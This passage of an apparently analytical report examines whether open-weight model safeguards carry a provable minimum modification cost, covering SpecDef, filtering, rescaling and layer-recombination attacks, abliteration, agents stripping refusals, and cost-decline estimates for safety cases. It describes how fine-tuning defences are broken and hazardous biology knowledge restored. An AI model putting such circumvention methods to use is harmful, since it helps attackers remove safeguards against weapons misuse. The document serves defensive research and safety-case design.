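Failed attacks can't establish a minimum cost, and even the strength figures for encryption are based only on the best known attack. A proof would be stronger evidence because it could cover attacks that nobody has tried. Researchers have looked for such a proof since at least 2024, mostly by studying how many training steps an attacker needs.

### What a proof would have to show

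Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions for a defended model:

- Resistance: harmful fine-tuning does not push the model's harmfulness above a threshold $\phi$ that the defender chooses. Strong resistance means that this holds for any number of steps, and weak resistance that it holds for a limited number, which the defender tries to make as large as possible.
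- Stability: before any attack, the defended model does ordinary tasks about as well as the undefended one.
- Generalisation: the resistance extends to harmful examples that the developer did not use.
- Trainability: people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the same number of steps. This condition is optional.

Weak resistance is similar to the modification-cost bound, with $\phi$ in place of $\varepsilon$, but it measures cost only in steps. The framework also covers only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with the desired answers. It does not cover reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights.

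A later paper defines what a guarantee would be. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, let $\tau(w; a)$ be the number of steps that attack $a$ needs to bring the loss on harmful data below a chosen level, starting from weights $w$. A certificate is a number $B$, calculated from some property of the released model, that satisfies

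$$B \le \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(w; a)$$

for every model in a stated class, where $\mathcal{A}$ is a stated family of attacks. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how many kinds of attack $\mathcal{A}$ contains.

### Why sharp curvature slows training

Rosati and colleagues, in the same paper that compared filtering with unlearning, looked for a guarantee in the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$, which is steep in one direction and shallow in the other. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $x$ overshoots further at every step and training fails. At $\eta = 0.01$, $x$ reaches its best value in one step, but $y$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes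 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the steep curvature rises from 100 to 10,000, the learning rate has to fall to about 0.0001, and $y$ then needs about 46,000 steps.

Accelerated gradient descent reduces this delay by carrying momentum from one step to the next. For a bowl-shaped (convex) loss whose curvature never exceeds $L$, Rosati and colleagues give the number of steps $k$ as

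$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert w_0 - w_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting point, $w_*$ is the best point, and $\epsilon$ is how far above the minimum the loss may remain. If the distance between the two points is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, raising the curvature from 100 to 10,000 raises the number of steps from 99 to 999, or about tenfold.

The formula suggests that a developer could also increase the distance $\lVert w_0 - w_* \rVert$. Rosati and colleagues dismiss this because a pretrained model already lies close to the weights an attacker wants, and earlier attempts to move it away did not work. They also reject trapping the attacker at a bad point where the slope is zero. Such points are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding randomness to the training, so the remaining option is curvature.

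### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. To see why they affect curvature, take a network with three weights that turns an input $x$ into $w_3 w_2 w_1 x$. The slope of the output with respect to $w_3$ is $w_2 w_1 x$, and that slope changes with $w_1$ at the rate $w_2 x$. The middle weight therefore sets how strongly the other two interact. For real networks, Rosati and colleagues prove that

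$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $\sigma_1(H)$ is its largest singular value, and $L$ is at least $\sigma_1(H)$. $W$ is one of the weight matrices, and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. The two cosines measure how well the main directions of $A$, $W$ and $C$ line up. Increasing $\sigma_1(W)$ raises the curvature unless a cosine is zero, which makes the bound zero. The developer can reduce the risk of a zero bound by raising several singular values in several layers.

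The defence SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation) multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts a new layer after each matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. If a weight is 2 and $\alpha$ is 1,000, the weight becomes 2,000 and the new layer multiplies by 0.001, so the output stays the same. But a training step that moved the new layer's weight from 0.001 to 0.002 would double the output, so an attacker has to take far smaller steps.

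Applying SpecDef to ten layers of the 20-billion-weight gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on general benchmarks moved by a point or less. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B and tried to restore the model's hazardous biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, the attacked model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, the model collapsed within about 13 steps in all three runs at each of the five learning rates. Collapse here means a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

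SpecDef did worse at protecting refusals, and a developer who chose too small an $\alpha$ would have helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning pushed harmfulness above 60% in 293 steps on the unprotected model and in 33 when $\alpha$ was 1,000, although at least one of those three runs also damaged the model. Every run collapsed at every learning rate only when $\alpha$ was a million. Rosati and colleagues explain that optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the size of each weight's steps, can learn faster from the larger gradients until $\alpha$ is high enough to break training.

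SpecDef also fails the trainability condition, because it obstructs fine-tuning on any data. A hospital couldn't fine-tune the protected model on its discharge summaries.

### Steps that suffice and steps that are needed

The sign $\ge$ makes the accelerated-descent formula look like a minimum, but its proof starts from a limit on how much loss can remain after $k$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(w_k) - \mathcal{L}(w_*) \le \frac{2L\,\lVert w_0 - w_* \rVert^2}{(k+1)^2}.$$

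Setting the right-hand side equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $k$ gives a sufficient number of steps, but the proof doesn't rule out success in fewer. For example, if the loss has a curvature of 10,000 in every direction, one step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001 reaches the minimum exactly, while the formula gives 999 steps. Raising the curvature therefore weakens the attacker's guarantee of quick success but doesn't guarantee slow progress.

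Rosati and colleagues chose accelerated descent because no method that uses only gradients has a better worst-case rate. Some convex loss with curvature up to $L$ therefore takes about that long, but the loss an attacker faces on a particular model may be much easier. The formula also assumes a convex loss, a learning rate of at most $1/L$ and gradients calculated from the whole dataset, and fine-tuning a language model normally meets none of these conditions exactly. Rosati and colleagues leave out optimisers like Adam because their proven rates are worse, but an optimiser with a worse guarantee isn't necessarily slower in practice, as the 33-step result shows.

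They extend the argument to methods that use curvature as well as slope, and they tested three such optimisers. The best, Muon, still collapsed in every run once $\alpha$ reached 100,000. This is good experimental evidence that SpecDef disrupts ordinary training, but the formulas don't prove a minimum modification cost.

A related approach uses the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, proposed raising it for harmful tasks. They analysed a linear model and an attacker who trains only a final linear layer on top of it, which is far simpler than fine-tuning a language model. Nguyen and colleagues object that a large condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient, and they prove a true lower limit on the loss that remains. Let $G_t$ be the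 gap between the loss after $t$ steps and its minimum, and $g_t$ the gradient at that point. When $\kappa$ is above 2 and the learning rate is neither extremely small nor large enough to break training, their result for a single step amounts to

$$G_{t+1} \ge \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^3 G_t - \left(\eta - \frac{1}{\kappa\,\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)\lVert g_t\rVert^2,$$

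where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. Suppose the curvature runs from 1 to 10,000, the gap is 1 and the learning rate is 0.0001. The squared length of the gradient can then be anything from 2 to 20,000. If it is 2, the gap after the step is at least 0.9995, so the attacker has made almost no progress. If it is 20,000, the right-hand side is about $-1$. A gap can't be negative anyway, so the theorem then gives no protection at all, although the condition number is the same.

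This explains why Nguyen and colleagues' defence, BECON, also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. But the theorem holds only if the gradients stay small along the attacker's whole path, and the developer controls them only near the start. It also assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent and that the loss curves upwards everywhere, which neural network losses do not. In practice, raising the learning rate tenfold removed most of BECON's protection. The theorem therefore gives a valid lower bound only for attackers much weaker than those a developer has to worry about.

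### What it costs to undo the slowdown

Rosati and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about SpecDef can combine each inserted layer with the one it compensates for and get the original matrix back. SpecDef adds almost nothing to the modification cost for such an attacker.

The paper also proves a more general limit, since a developer might try to hide the change better. Let $M$ be the largest singular value among a network's $n$ weight matrices. By inserting at most $(k-1)n$ extra layers, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to $M^{1/k}$ without changing the model's outputs. For instance, three successive stretches of 100 can replace one stretch of a million, and six can replace a stretch of a trillion. The attacker's model grows in proportion to $k$, which grows only with the logarithm of the developer's multiplier.

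When Rosati and colleagues protected a single layer, adding one layer undid an $\alpha$ of 100,000, adding two undid a million and adding three undid a billion. Fine-tuning then restored a WMDP-Bio score of about 60% in 30 to 130 steps. They also protected every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model that lost its refusals within ten steps when unprotected. Undoing an $\alpha$ of ten million took roughly ten times as many weights, which raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If ten steps were still enough, the attack would take 75 seconds instead of 27. The extra memory would be a greater obstacle for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but it would mainly stop people who could barely afford to fine-tune that model anyway.

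The theorem gives a number of extra layers that is enough for an attack, so it too sets an upper limit on the modification cost. Rosati and colleagues think lower-cost attacks are unlikely but don't prove it, and recombining SpecDef's own layers is one such attack.

A companion theorem establishes which defences this covers. It assumes that the inputs are limited in size and that the network's activation functions, the simple non-linear operations between its matrices, don't amplify their inputs much. Under those conditions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any defence that slows training by raising curvature as far as necessary, without changing the outputs, must therefore work through the weights, where the attacker can reverse it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that every method that works by maximising training time is open to this attack. Their proof doesn't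 cover all such methods, since BECON and similar defences flatten the loss instead. For those they rely on experiments, in which sharpening the curvature weakened most of the earlier defences they tested.

The theorem applies only to defences that work by slowing training. Rosati and colleagues suggest some that work differently: hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that it is running approved software; functional encryption, which lets someone compute an agreed result from encrypted data without seeing the data; and model compilation. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also mentions cryptographic methods that block unauthorised changes to the weights. These defences could perhaps support a real minimum cost, but they restrict what people can do with the weights, and the main reason for releasing open weights is to let people run and alter them freely.

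### Does missing knowledge guarantee a minimum?

Filtering instead leaves out the information the attacker wants. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that this alone can't certify a minimum number of training steps. Their example is a model with one weight, $a$, that predicts $aX$, where $X$ is either $1$ or $-1$ and the right answer is $X$. At $a = 0$ the model always predicts zero, so its output carries no information about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ and its slope at zero is $-1$, so one step with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ to 1 and makes every prediction correct. A certificate based only on the amount of missing information would also have to cover this model, so it could guarantee at most one step.

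Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also attacked O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model after rescaling some of its weights. The rescaling takes a single pass over those weights and leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Fine-tuning for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions then brought the model's score on those same questions to 69.3%, compared with 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

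The results on questions the models had not trained on are less damaging to the case for filtering. The rescaled model scored 54.0%, compared with 45.3% for the filtered model without rescaling and 60.0% for the unfiltered one. Rescaling closed more than half of the gap, and the remaining difference is uncertain because there were three runs per model, with a spread of about five points. The experiment does show that a developer can't assume the number of steps one version of a filtered model withstands depends only on what the model knows. The earlier paper by Rosati and colleagues supports this conclusion. The filtered model passed 60% in about 200 steps when they calculated each step from more examples, at the same learning rate where it had previously withstood all 510.

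All these results are measured in training steps, so they don't cover abliteration or prefills, which require no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* argues that attackers are likely to try such methods before fine-tuning. SpecDef is designed to leave a model's outputs unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to hinder abliteration or prefills.

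A minimum amount of data is easier to prove than a minimum number of steps, and it would cover every kind of attack. Take the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated four-option questions, and suppose that nothing in the weights helps to answer them. If an attacker supplies $m$ answers and nothing about the rest, the model's expected score is

$$\frac{m}{1000} + \frac14\left(1 - \frac{m}{1000}\right).$$

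The attacker must supply at least 467 answers to reach 60%, whether by fine-tuning, editing the weights or putting them in the prompt. In real biology the model could infer some of the answers from what it already knows, so the minimum would be lower. Collecting 467 answers would also take little effort if someone had already published them.

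## How long does a modification-cost bound last?

A modification-cost bound describes the cost of modifying a model on a particular date. Suppose a developer states in 2026 that an attacker must spend at least \$10,000 to make a model help with weapons, and a reader finds in 2029 that the statement is false. Computing may have become cheaper, so that the \$10,000 attack now costs \$3,000, or somebody may have published an attack that costs \$40.

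Falling prices gradually lower the modification cost, so a developer can plan around them. A new attack usually shows that the cost was already lower than people thought. If the \$40 attack would have worked in 2026, the bound was already false when the developer published it.

### Falling prices

Suppose the cheapest attack costs $C_0$ today and its price falls by a factor of $g$ every year, so that after $t$ years it costs $C_0/g^t$. The bound stops excluding an attacker with a budget of $B$ when the price reaches $B$, which takes

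$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln g}$$

years. If an attack costs \$100,000 and $g$ is 1.4, the price comes within reach of someone with \$10,000 after about 6.8 years. A negative answer means that the attacker can already afford the attack.

The filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* withstood more fine-tuning than any other protected model. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their four attacks took a total of 17 hours on two GPUs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* uses that total to estimate that one attack would cost about \$50, at \$5 per GPU-hour. All four would cost \$170, so \$200 is a generous estimate for the compute, but it excludes labour and the work of finding suitable text.

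A safeguard that costs \$200 to remove doesn't delay an attacker with \$10,000. The formula gives about minus 11.6 years when $g$ is 1.4. At the same $g$, someone who could spend only \$50 would have to wait 4.1 years. If $g$ were 4.2, that wait would be about one year.

A $g$ of 1.4 accounts only for cheaper chips. Multiplying it by 3 to get 4.2 adds algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that achieve the same result with less computation. For an attack to still cost more than \$10,000 in three years, it would have to cost more than $10{,}000 \times 1.4^3 \approx \$27{,}000$ today if $g$ is 1.4, or $10{,}000 \times 4.2^3 \approx \$741{,}000$ if $g$ is 4.2. These amounts are about 140 and 3,700 times the \$200 cost of undoing the filter.

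The chip figure is now slightly out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two years at the faster pace would cut the cost of an attack to a quarter, while two years at the average pace would cut it to a little under half. Epoch uses purchase prices and manufacturers' listed speeds, but a small attacker would rent chips, and rental prices also depend on demand.

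The factor of 3 is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives its figure of about 3 a year from the falling price of running models, not from training costs, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with an older Epoch estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a factor of 60 by counting only models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model.

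| Yearly decline $g$ | What it includes | Cost needed today to stay above \$10,000 for three years | Time for a \$100,000 attack to fall to \$10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Chips, older figure | \$27,000 | 6.8 years |
| 1.49 | Chips, Epoch's current figure | \$33,000 | 5.8 years |
| 4.2 | 1.4 for chips, 3 for algorithms | \$741,000 | 1.6 years |
| 4.47 | 1.49 for chips, 3 for algorithms | \$893,000 | 1.5 years |
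| 89 | 1.49 for chips, 60 for algorithms | \$7.1 billion | 6 months |

It isn't clear that any of the algorithmic figures apply to an attack on released weights. They mostly describe how much less computation it takes to produce a new model of a given ability, and some of that saving presumably comes from new architectures and better pretraining data. Someone who fine-tunes a model released in 2026 has to work with the architecture it already has. Better optimisers and better-chosen training examples would still help an attacker, but there seems to be no measurement of how quickly they reduce the computation an attack needs.

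Small attackers may also gain less from algorithmic progress than large developers do. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances helped only those with a great deal of compute, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports evidence that much of the measured progress depends on scale. So a developer can treat the chip factor as a measurement with a known error, but the factor of 3 is a guess when applied to fine-tuning. The \$10,000 budget is a decision about which attackers to exclude.

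### Does a larger model buy more time?

If attackers needed the same number of fine-tuning tokens for models of every size, the cost of an attack would grow in proportion to model size. Researchers only began publishing measurements of this in 2026.

In the filtered models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, the computation needed to undo filtering grew about 7-fold as the number of weights grew 9-fold, because the number of tokens needed stayed nearly flat. When they also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, the computation grew about 49-fold. This result fits Casper and colleagues' suggestion that tamper-resistance training might work better if developers ran it for longer or during pretraining.

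Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, fine-tuned filtered models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. The number of fine-tuning tokens could still be the same at every size, because larger models are pretrained on more text. Their largest model, trained with individual medical words removed, was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. The 7,000-fold figure measures the ability lost to filtering, and restoring that ability by fine-tuning takes far less effort.

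*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives the only dollar estimate across model sizes. The researchers, several from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models that predict parts of protein sequences much as language models predict text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then measured how much fine-tuning on those proteins was needed to restore the lost performance. The computation required rose 9 to 16 times between 150 million and 650 million weights, and another 3 to 6 times between 650 million and 3 billion. Restoring the largest model cost between \$47 and \$79. The larger models learned more from each step, but filtering had also reduced their performance more, so they had more to recover.

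This trend is rough. The researchers trained each model once and tested the largest one at only four points during fine-tuning. They also trained models of every size on the same amount of data, which is not how developers usually train language models.

If the cost of undoing filtering grows in proportion to the number of weights, starting from \$200 at 7 billion, it reaches \$10,000 at about 350 billion weights. For the cost to stay above \$10,000 for three years as chip prices fall, the model would need about 1.2 trillion weights. If the starting cost is \$50, both sizes are four times as large. These estimates extrapolate a hundredfold or more beyond the largest model in any of the three studies, but they suggest that filtering alone could stop an attacker with \$10,000 to spend only in the very largest open models.

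The protein researchers left out the cost of finding and preparing data, which is reasonable because most protein sequences are public. When the data are not public, cheaper chips don't reduce that cost, but it drops to almost nothing once somebody posts the dataset. The researchers were encouraged that their models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict that family well, and did not generalize from other families. Controlling access to data could therefore hold up longer than a compute bound.

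### The price of a substitute

The price of an equivalent model, which caps any modification cost, falls over time too. Let $R_0$ be the price of training one from scratch today, and let that price fall by a factor of $r$ each year. After $t$ years, the most that protection can force an attacker to pay is

$$\min\left\{\frac{C_0}{g^t},\ \frac{R_0}{r^t}\right\}.$$

Algorithmic progress applies in full to training a new model, so $r$ is probably larger than $g$. Suppose a model costs \$10 million to train, and its safeguard, far better than any that exists, costs \$1 million to undo. With $g$ at 1.49 and $r$ at 4.47, the two costs are equal after about 2.1 years. After three years, undoing the safeguard still costs about \$302,000, but training a substitute costs only \$112,000. The more a safeguard costs to undo, the sooner training a substitute becomes cheaper.

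Most attackers would download a substitute rather than train one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* warns that open-weight models may continue to spread the dangerous abilities of leading models a few months after those models come out. If a protected open model matched the best closed models on its release day, an equally capable unprotected model might be released within those few months. An attacker would then pay a few dollars to remove the new model's refusals, even if the protected model's safeguard would hold for another five years. If comparable open models are already available, the bound makes no difference to attackers from the start.

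When a bound depends on the model lacking some knowledge, a substitute has to contain that knowledge. A developer who filters out hazardous biology therefore gains more time if other developers filter it out too, and can lose all of that time if one of them doesn't.

According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it posed no "substantially" greater danger than existing models. That kind of comparison gets easier to defend as other models improve, while a modification-cost bound gets harder to defend over the same period. A developer who relies on both should expect the argument for release to shift from the bound to the comparison.

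### When an agent supplies the skill

A limit on skill, such as one that excludes anyone less able than a competent programmer, weakens as AI agents become able to do a programmer's work.

*PostTrainBench* (March 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a useful product. An agent receives a small pretrained model and a target test. It can write and run code, search for training data and choose any method, but it cannot train on the test questions. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had fine-tuned. But on narrow tasks with a clear score, agents could do better than human engineers.

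Removing refusals is a narrow task, and an agent can score its progress by counting the requests the model still refuses. It is also much easier than the tasks in *PostTrainBench*, which include mathematics, coding and medical questions. *PostTrainBench* didn't test attacks on safeguards, so its relevance to them is inferred. The inference is fairly safe, because free tools already remove refusals without any agent. It matters more for filtered or specially protected models, where an attacker has to gather data, try settings and notice failed runs, as the agents in the benchmark had to do.

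An attacker would still need a capable agent. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which gives agents extra structure for the same kind of work, reports poor results from smaller agent models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The company behind a stronger commercial agent can refuse such jobs or close the account. An agent that runs on open weights lacks that protection, because the attacker can remove its refusals first.

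If an agent can stand in for an expert, ENISA's scoring no longer adds two points for needing one, and the attacker pays for the agent's running time instead. One new product could do this to every protected model at once, so a skill limit that has held for years may fail in a single month. A developer who wants to include a skill limit should give the task to a novice with the best agent available and report how far the novice gets.

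### How quickly new attacks arrive

The table lists five defences and, for each, the earliest published work by outsiders that at least partly undid it. Someone may have found an attack sooner without publishing it, so the number of months is an upper limit on how long each defence lasted.

| Defence | Published | Outside attack | Months | What the outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024, Qi and colleagues | 7 | Reordering the training examples restored harmful answers |
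| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024, Qi and colleagues | 4 | Changing the random seed was enough |
| Evo 2's missing viral genomes | February 2025 | October 2025, *Best Practices* | 8 | Partial: better prediction of the missing sequences within 100 steps |
| SEAM | May 2025 | May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* | 12 | Abliteration removed most refusals |
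| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | August 2025 | February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues | 6 | Partial: 60% on hazardous biology questions after 126 steps of training on the same benchmark |

The Evo 2 entry refers to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). Its result is weaker than the others because fine-tuning made the model much better at predicting the missing sequences but only slightly better at predicting how dangerous a virus is. The paper also found signs that the model had some of this knowledge before fine-tuning, despite the filter.

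Half of these defences were broken within about seven months. If that rate held, a new defence would have a chance of $0.5^{36/7}$, or about 3%, of lasting three years. This estimate is crude because it rests on five cases and leaves out defences that no outsider has tried to break. The delays also depend more on when researchers tried an attack than on how hard the attack was. Still, for a developer planning for three years, a new attack is a greater risk than cheaper chips.

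A new attack can reduce the cost of modifying a model as much as many years of falling chip prices would. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues trained a very small BERT model to remove its knowledge of two categories of news, then fine-tuned it to restore that knowledge. This took 280 steps from the weights as they were, and 25 steps when the researchers first rescaled some of the weights without changing the model's outputs. At Epoch's rate of decline, chip prices would take about six years to produce the same elevenfold saving. The comparison used one random seed on a tiny model, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its usual size.

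Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model in the opposite direction. This raised the number of steps it needed to reach 60% on its training questions from 125 to 225, more than the 150 that the filtered model needed. An attacker could undo the rescaling just as easily, so a developer could publish an accurate step count and an attacker could nearly halve it the next day.

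### Two estimates that aged

Encryption has a longer record of both kinds of failure. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became a US government standard in 1977, with 56-bit keys and so about 72 quadrillion possible keys. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a \$20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than \$250,000. Diffie and Hellman had described this attack, so people had 21 years' warning as its cost fell.

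RSA-129 went differently. In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, and anyone who could split the number into its two prime factors could read it. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 a team that had recruited about 600 volunteers over the internet factored the number after eight months of work. Faster computers explain only part of the gap. The estimate had also assumed the factoring methods of 1977, and mathematicians had since invented better ones.

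Bounds on model weights look more like the RSA-129 estimate, since they depend on the best attack found so far. They have also had less testing. People had been factoring numbers for centuries before 1977, whereas most of the defences in the table had been public for less than a year before somebody broke them.

### Putting a date on the bound

When DES became too weak, its users could encrypt new messages with longer keys, but they could not protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded. Copies of a released model are like those recorded messages, because a better defence protects only later models. Open weights can "spread irreversibly", according to a paper quoted in The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, and Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. The developer therefore has to decide before release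 whether the consequences would be acceptable after the bound has lapsed.

NIST puts dates on encryption in advance. Its key-management guidance stops allowing 112-bit security for newly protected data after 2030. A bound on a model's weights could carry the same sort of date, along with enough detail for a reader to tell whether it still holds:

- **The claim.** A fingerprint of the released file, the tolerated level of the propensity, the usefulness test, and the limits on compute, data, skill and time.
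- **Attacks tried.** Each kind of attack, the settings and number of runs, who ran them, what they knew about the defence, and which AI agents they used.
- **Date and prices.** The day testing ended, the price of a GPU-hour, and the yearly decline that the developer assumes.
- **Expiry rule.** The date after which nobody should rely on the bound unless testers have repeated the work.
- **Triggers for review.** Events that reopen the question before that date.

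Suppose the cheapest attack testers find on a model costs \$50,000, they have good reason to think they would have found any cheaper one, and the developer wants to exclude attackers with \$10,000. The formula gives the bound a lifetime of 4.0 years if only chips improve, and 1.1 years if better algorithms also help attackers as much as they help developers. The second assumption is a guess, so a cautious developer would plan on 1.1 years. Outsiders also attacked every defence in the table within twelve months, so a sensible expiry date is a year after testing ended, or sooner. To renew the bound, testers should attack the same file again using current methods, prices and agents, because rerunning the old attacks would show only that those attacks still fail.

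Some events should trigger a review at once:

- a published attack on the same defence, or on another that works the same way;
- the release of an unprotected open model with similar abilities;
- a dataset that supplies what the bound assumed an attacker would have to collect;
- an agent that can carry out an attack which previously needed an expert;
- a fall in GPU prices faster than the developer assumed.

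A review can also narrow the claim, as Tamirisa and colleagues did for TAR, although readers had to compare two versions of the paper to notice. No review is needed if someone posts an altered copy on a public website. If that copy complies with the requests that the original refused and has kept its general ability, the bound ends that day, because the next person only has to download it.

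## What can a modification-cost bound support in a safety case?

A developer who publishes a modification-cost bound presumably wants to use it as one step in a safety case for a decision, such as releasing a model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer accepts that it can, but argues that safeguards keep people from using the ability. A bound could extend either kind to altered copies of the model. The developer would argue that it takes too many resources to restore a filtered model's missing knowledge, or to remove the refusals from a model that knows how to make a weapon but won't help.

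### A case built on effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a control case for an imaginary assistant that runs on the developer's servers. Their attacker is a novice with less than \$30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes. The developer then feeds those times into a model of how much harm the assistant would add. Its central equation is

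$$p_{\text{post}}\bigl(r/Q + E(r)\bigr) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

Here $r$ is the number of harmful requests the assistant has answered, $Q$ is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. The functions $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ give the attacker's chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards. The safeguards delay attackers, and some give up before they have enough answers, but $r$ answers help an attacker as much with safeguards as without them.

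Suppose an attacker needs 180 answers and asks for three a day, which takes 60 days. If getting past the safeguards adds a day for every three answers, the attempt takes 120 days. But the attacker only has to modify the weights once, so if that takes ten days, the attempt takes 70 days, and the next 180 answers bring no further delay. If someone has already posted a modified copy, $E(r)$ shrinks to the time needed to download it. A one-time delay therefore has to be long compared with the whole attempt before it deters many people.

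Two of Clymer and colleagues' claims depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The first is that the developer will correct the deployment within a month of learning that the risk is approaching the threshold. That is soon enough in their simulation, where the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after somebody finds a way around every safeguard. The second is that the safeguards will stay in place, because nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Neither claim holds for weights that outsiders possess. Their case covers only assistants on the developer's servers, so a developer who adapts it to released weights has to replace the first claim with an expiry date and the second with a modification-cost bound.

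### An example argument

For the hypothetical model from the end of the last section, the cheapest attack that testers found costs \$50,000. The developer wants to exclude attackers with budgets of up to \$10,000 who seek help with biological weapons.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Until the expiry date, releasing the weights keeps the expected harm below a stated threshold | The four steps below | A failure in any of them, or harm from the model as released |
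| Attacker budget | The people this model would help most have less than \$10,000 | Assessment by weapons experts | Somebody richer alters the model and shares it |
| Measured cost | The cheapest successful attack costs \$50,000 to carry out | Records of every run, its price and its results | The figure includes search costs that a second attacker wouldn't pay, or the usefulness test wrongly rejected a cheaper attack |
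| Attack search | Testers would have found an attack under \$10,000 if one existed | Outside testers, several kinds of attack, checks on an unprotected copy | One cheaper attack |
| Expiry | The cost stays above \$10,000 for a year | Price trends and the date of the tests | A new method, an unprotected substitute or a more capable AI agent |

The \$10,000 attacker budget has to cover the best-resourced person who would alter the model and share the result, rather than the person who wants the weapon. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts people who might misuse an open model into four groups, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Ordinary users can download a copy that a better-equipped group has altered, and whoever altered it may have no interest in weapons. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI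 Models*, counts 7,000 models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed, and presumably few of those people had biology in mind.

The attack search doesn't have to give certainty. Suppose the expected yearly harm from the release is 1 unit if the bound holds and 20 units if it doesn't, and the threshold is 2.5. If $x$ is the probability that an attack under \$10,000 exists, the expected harm is

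$$(1-x)\times 1 + x \times 20 = 1 + 19x,$$

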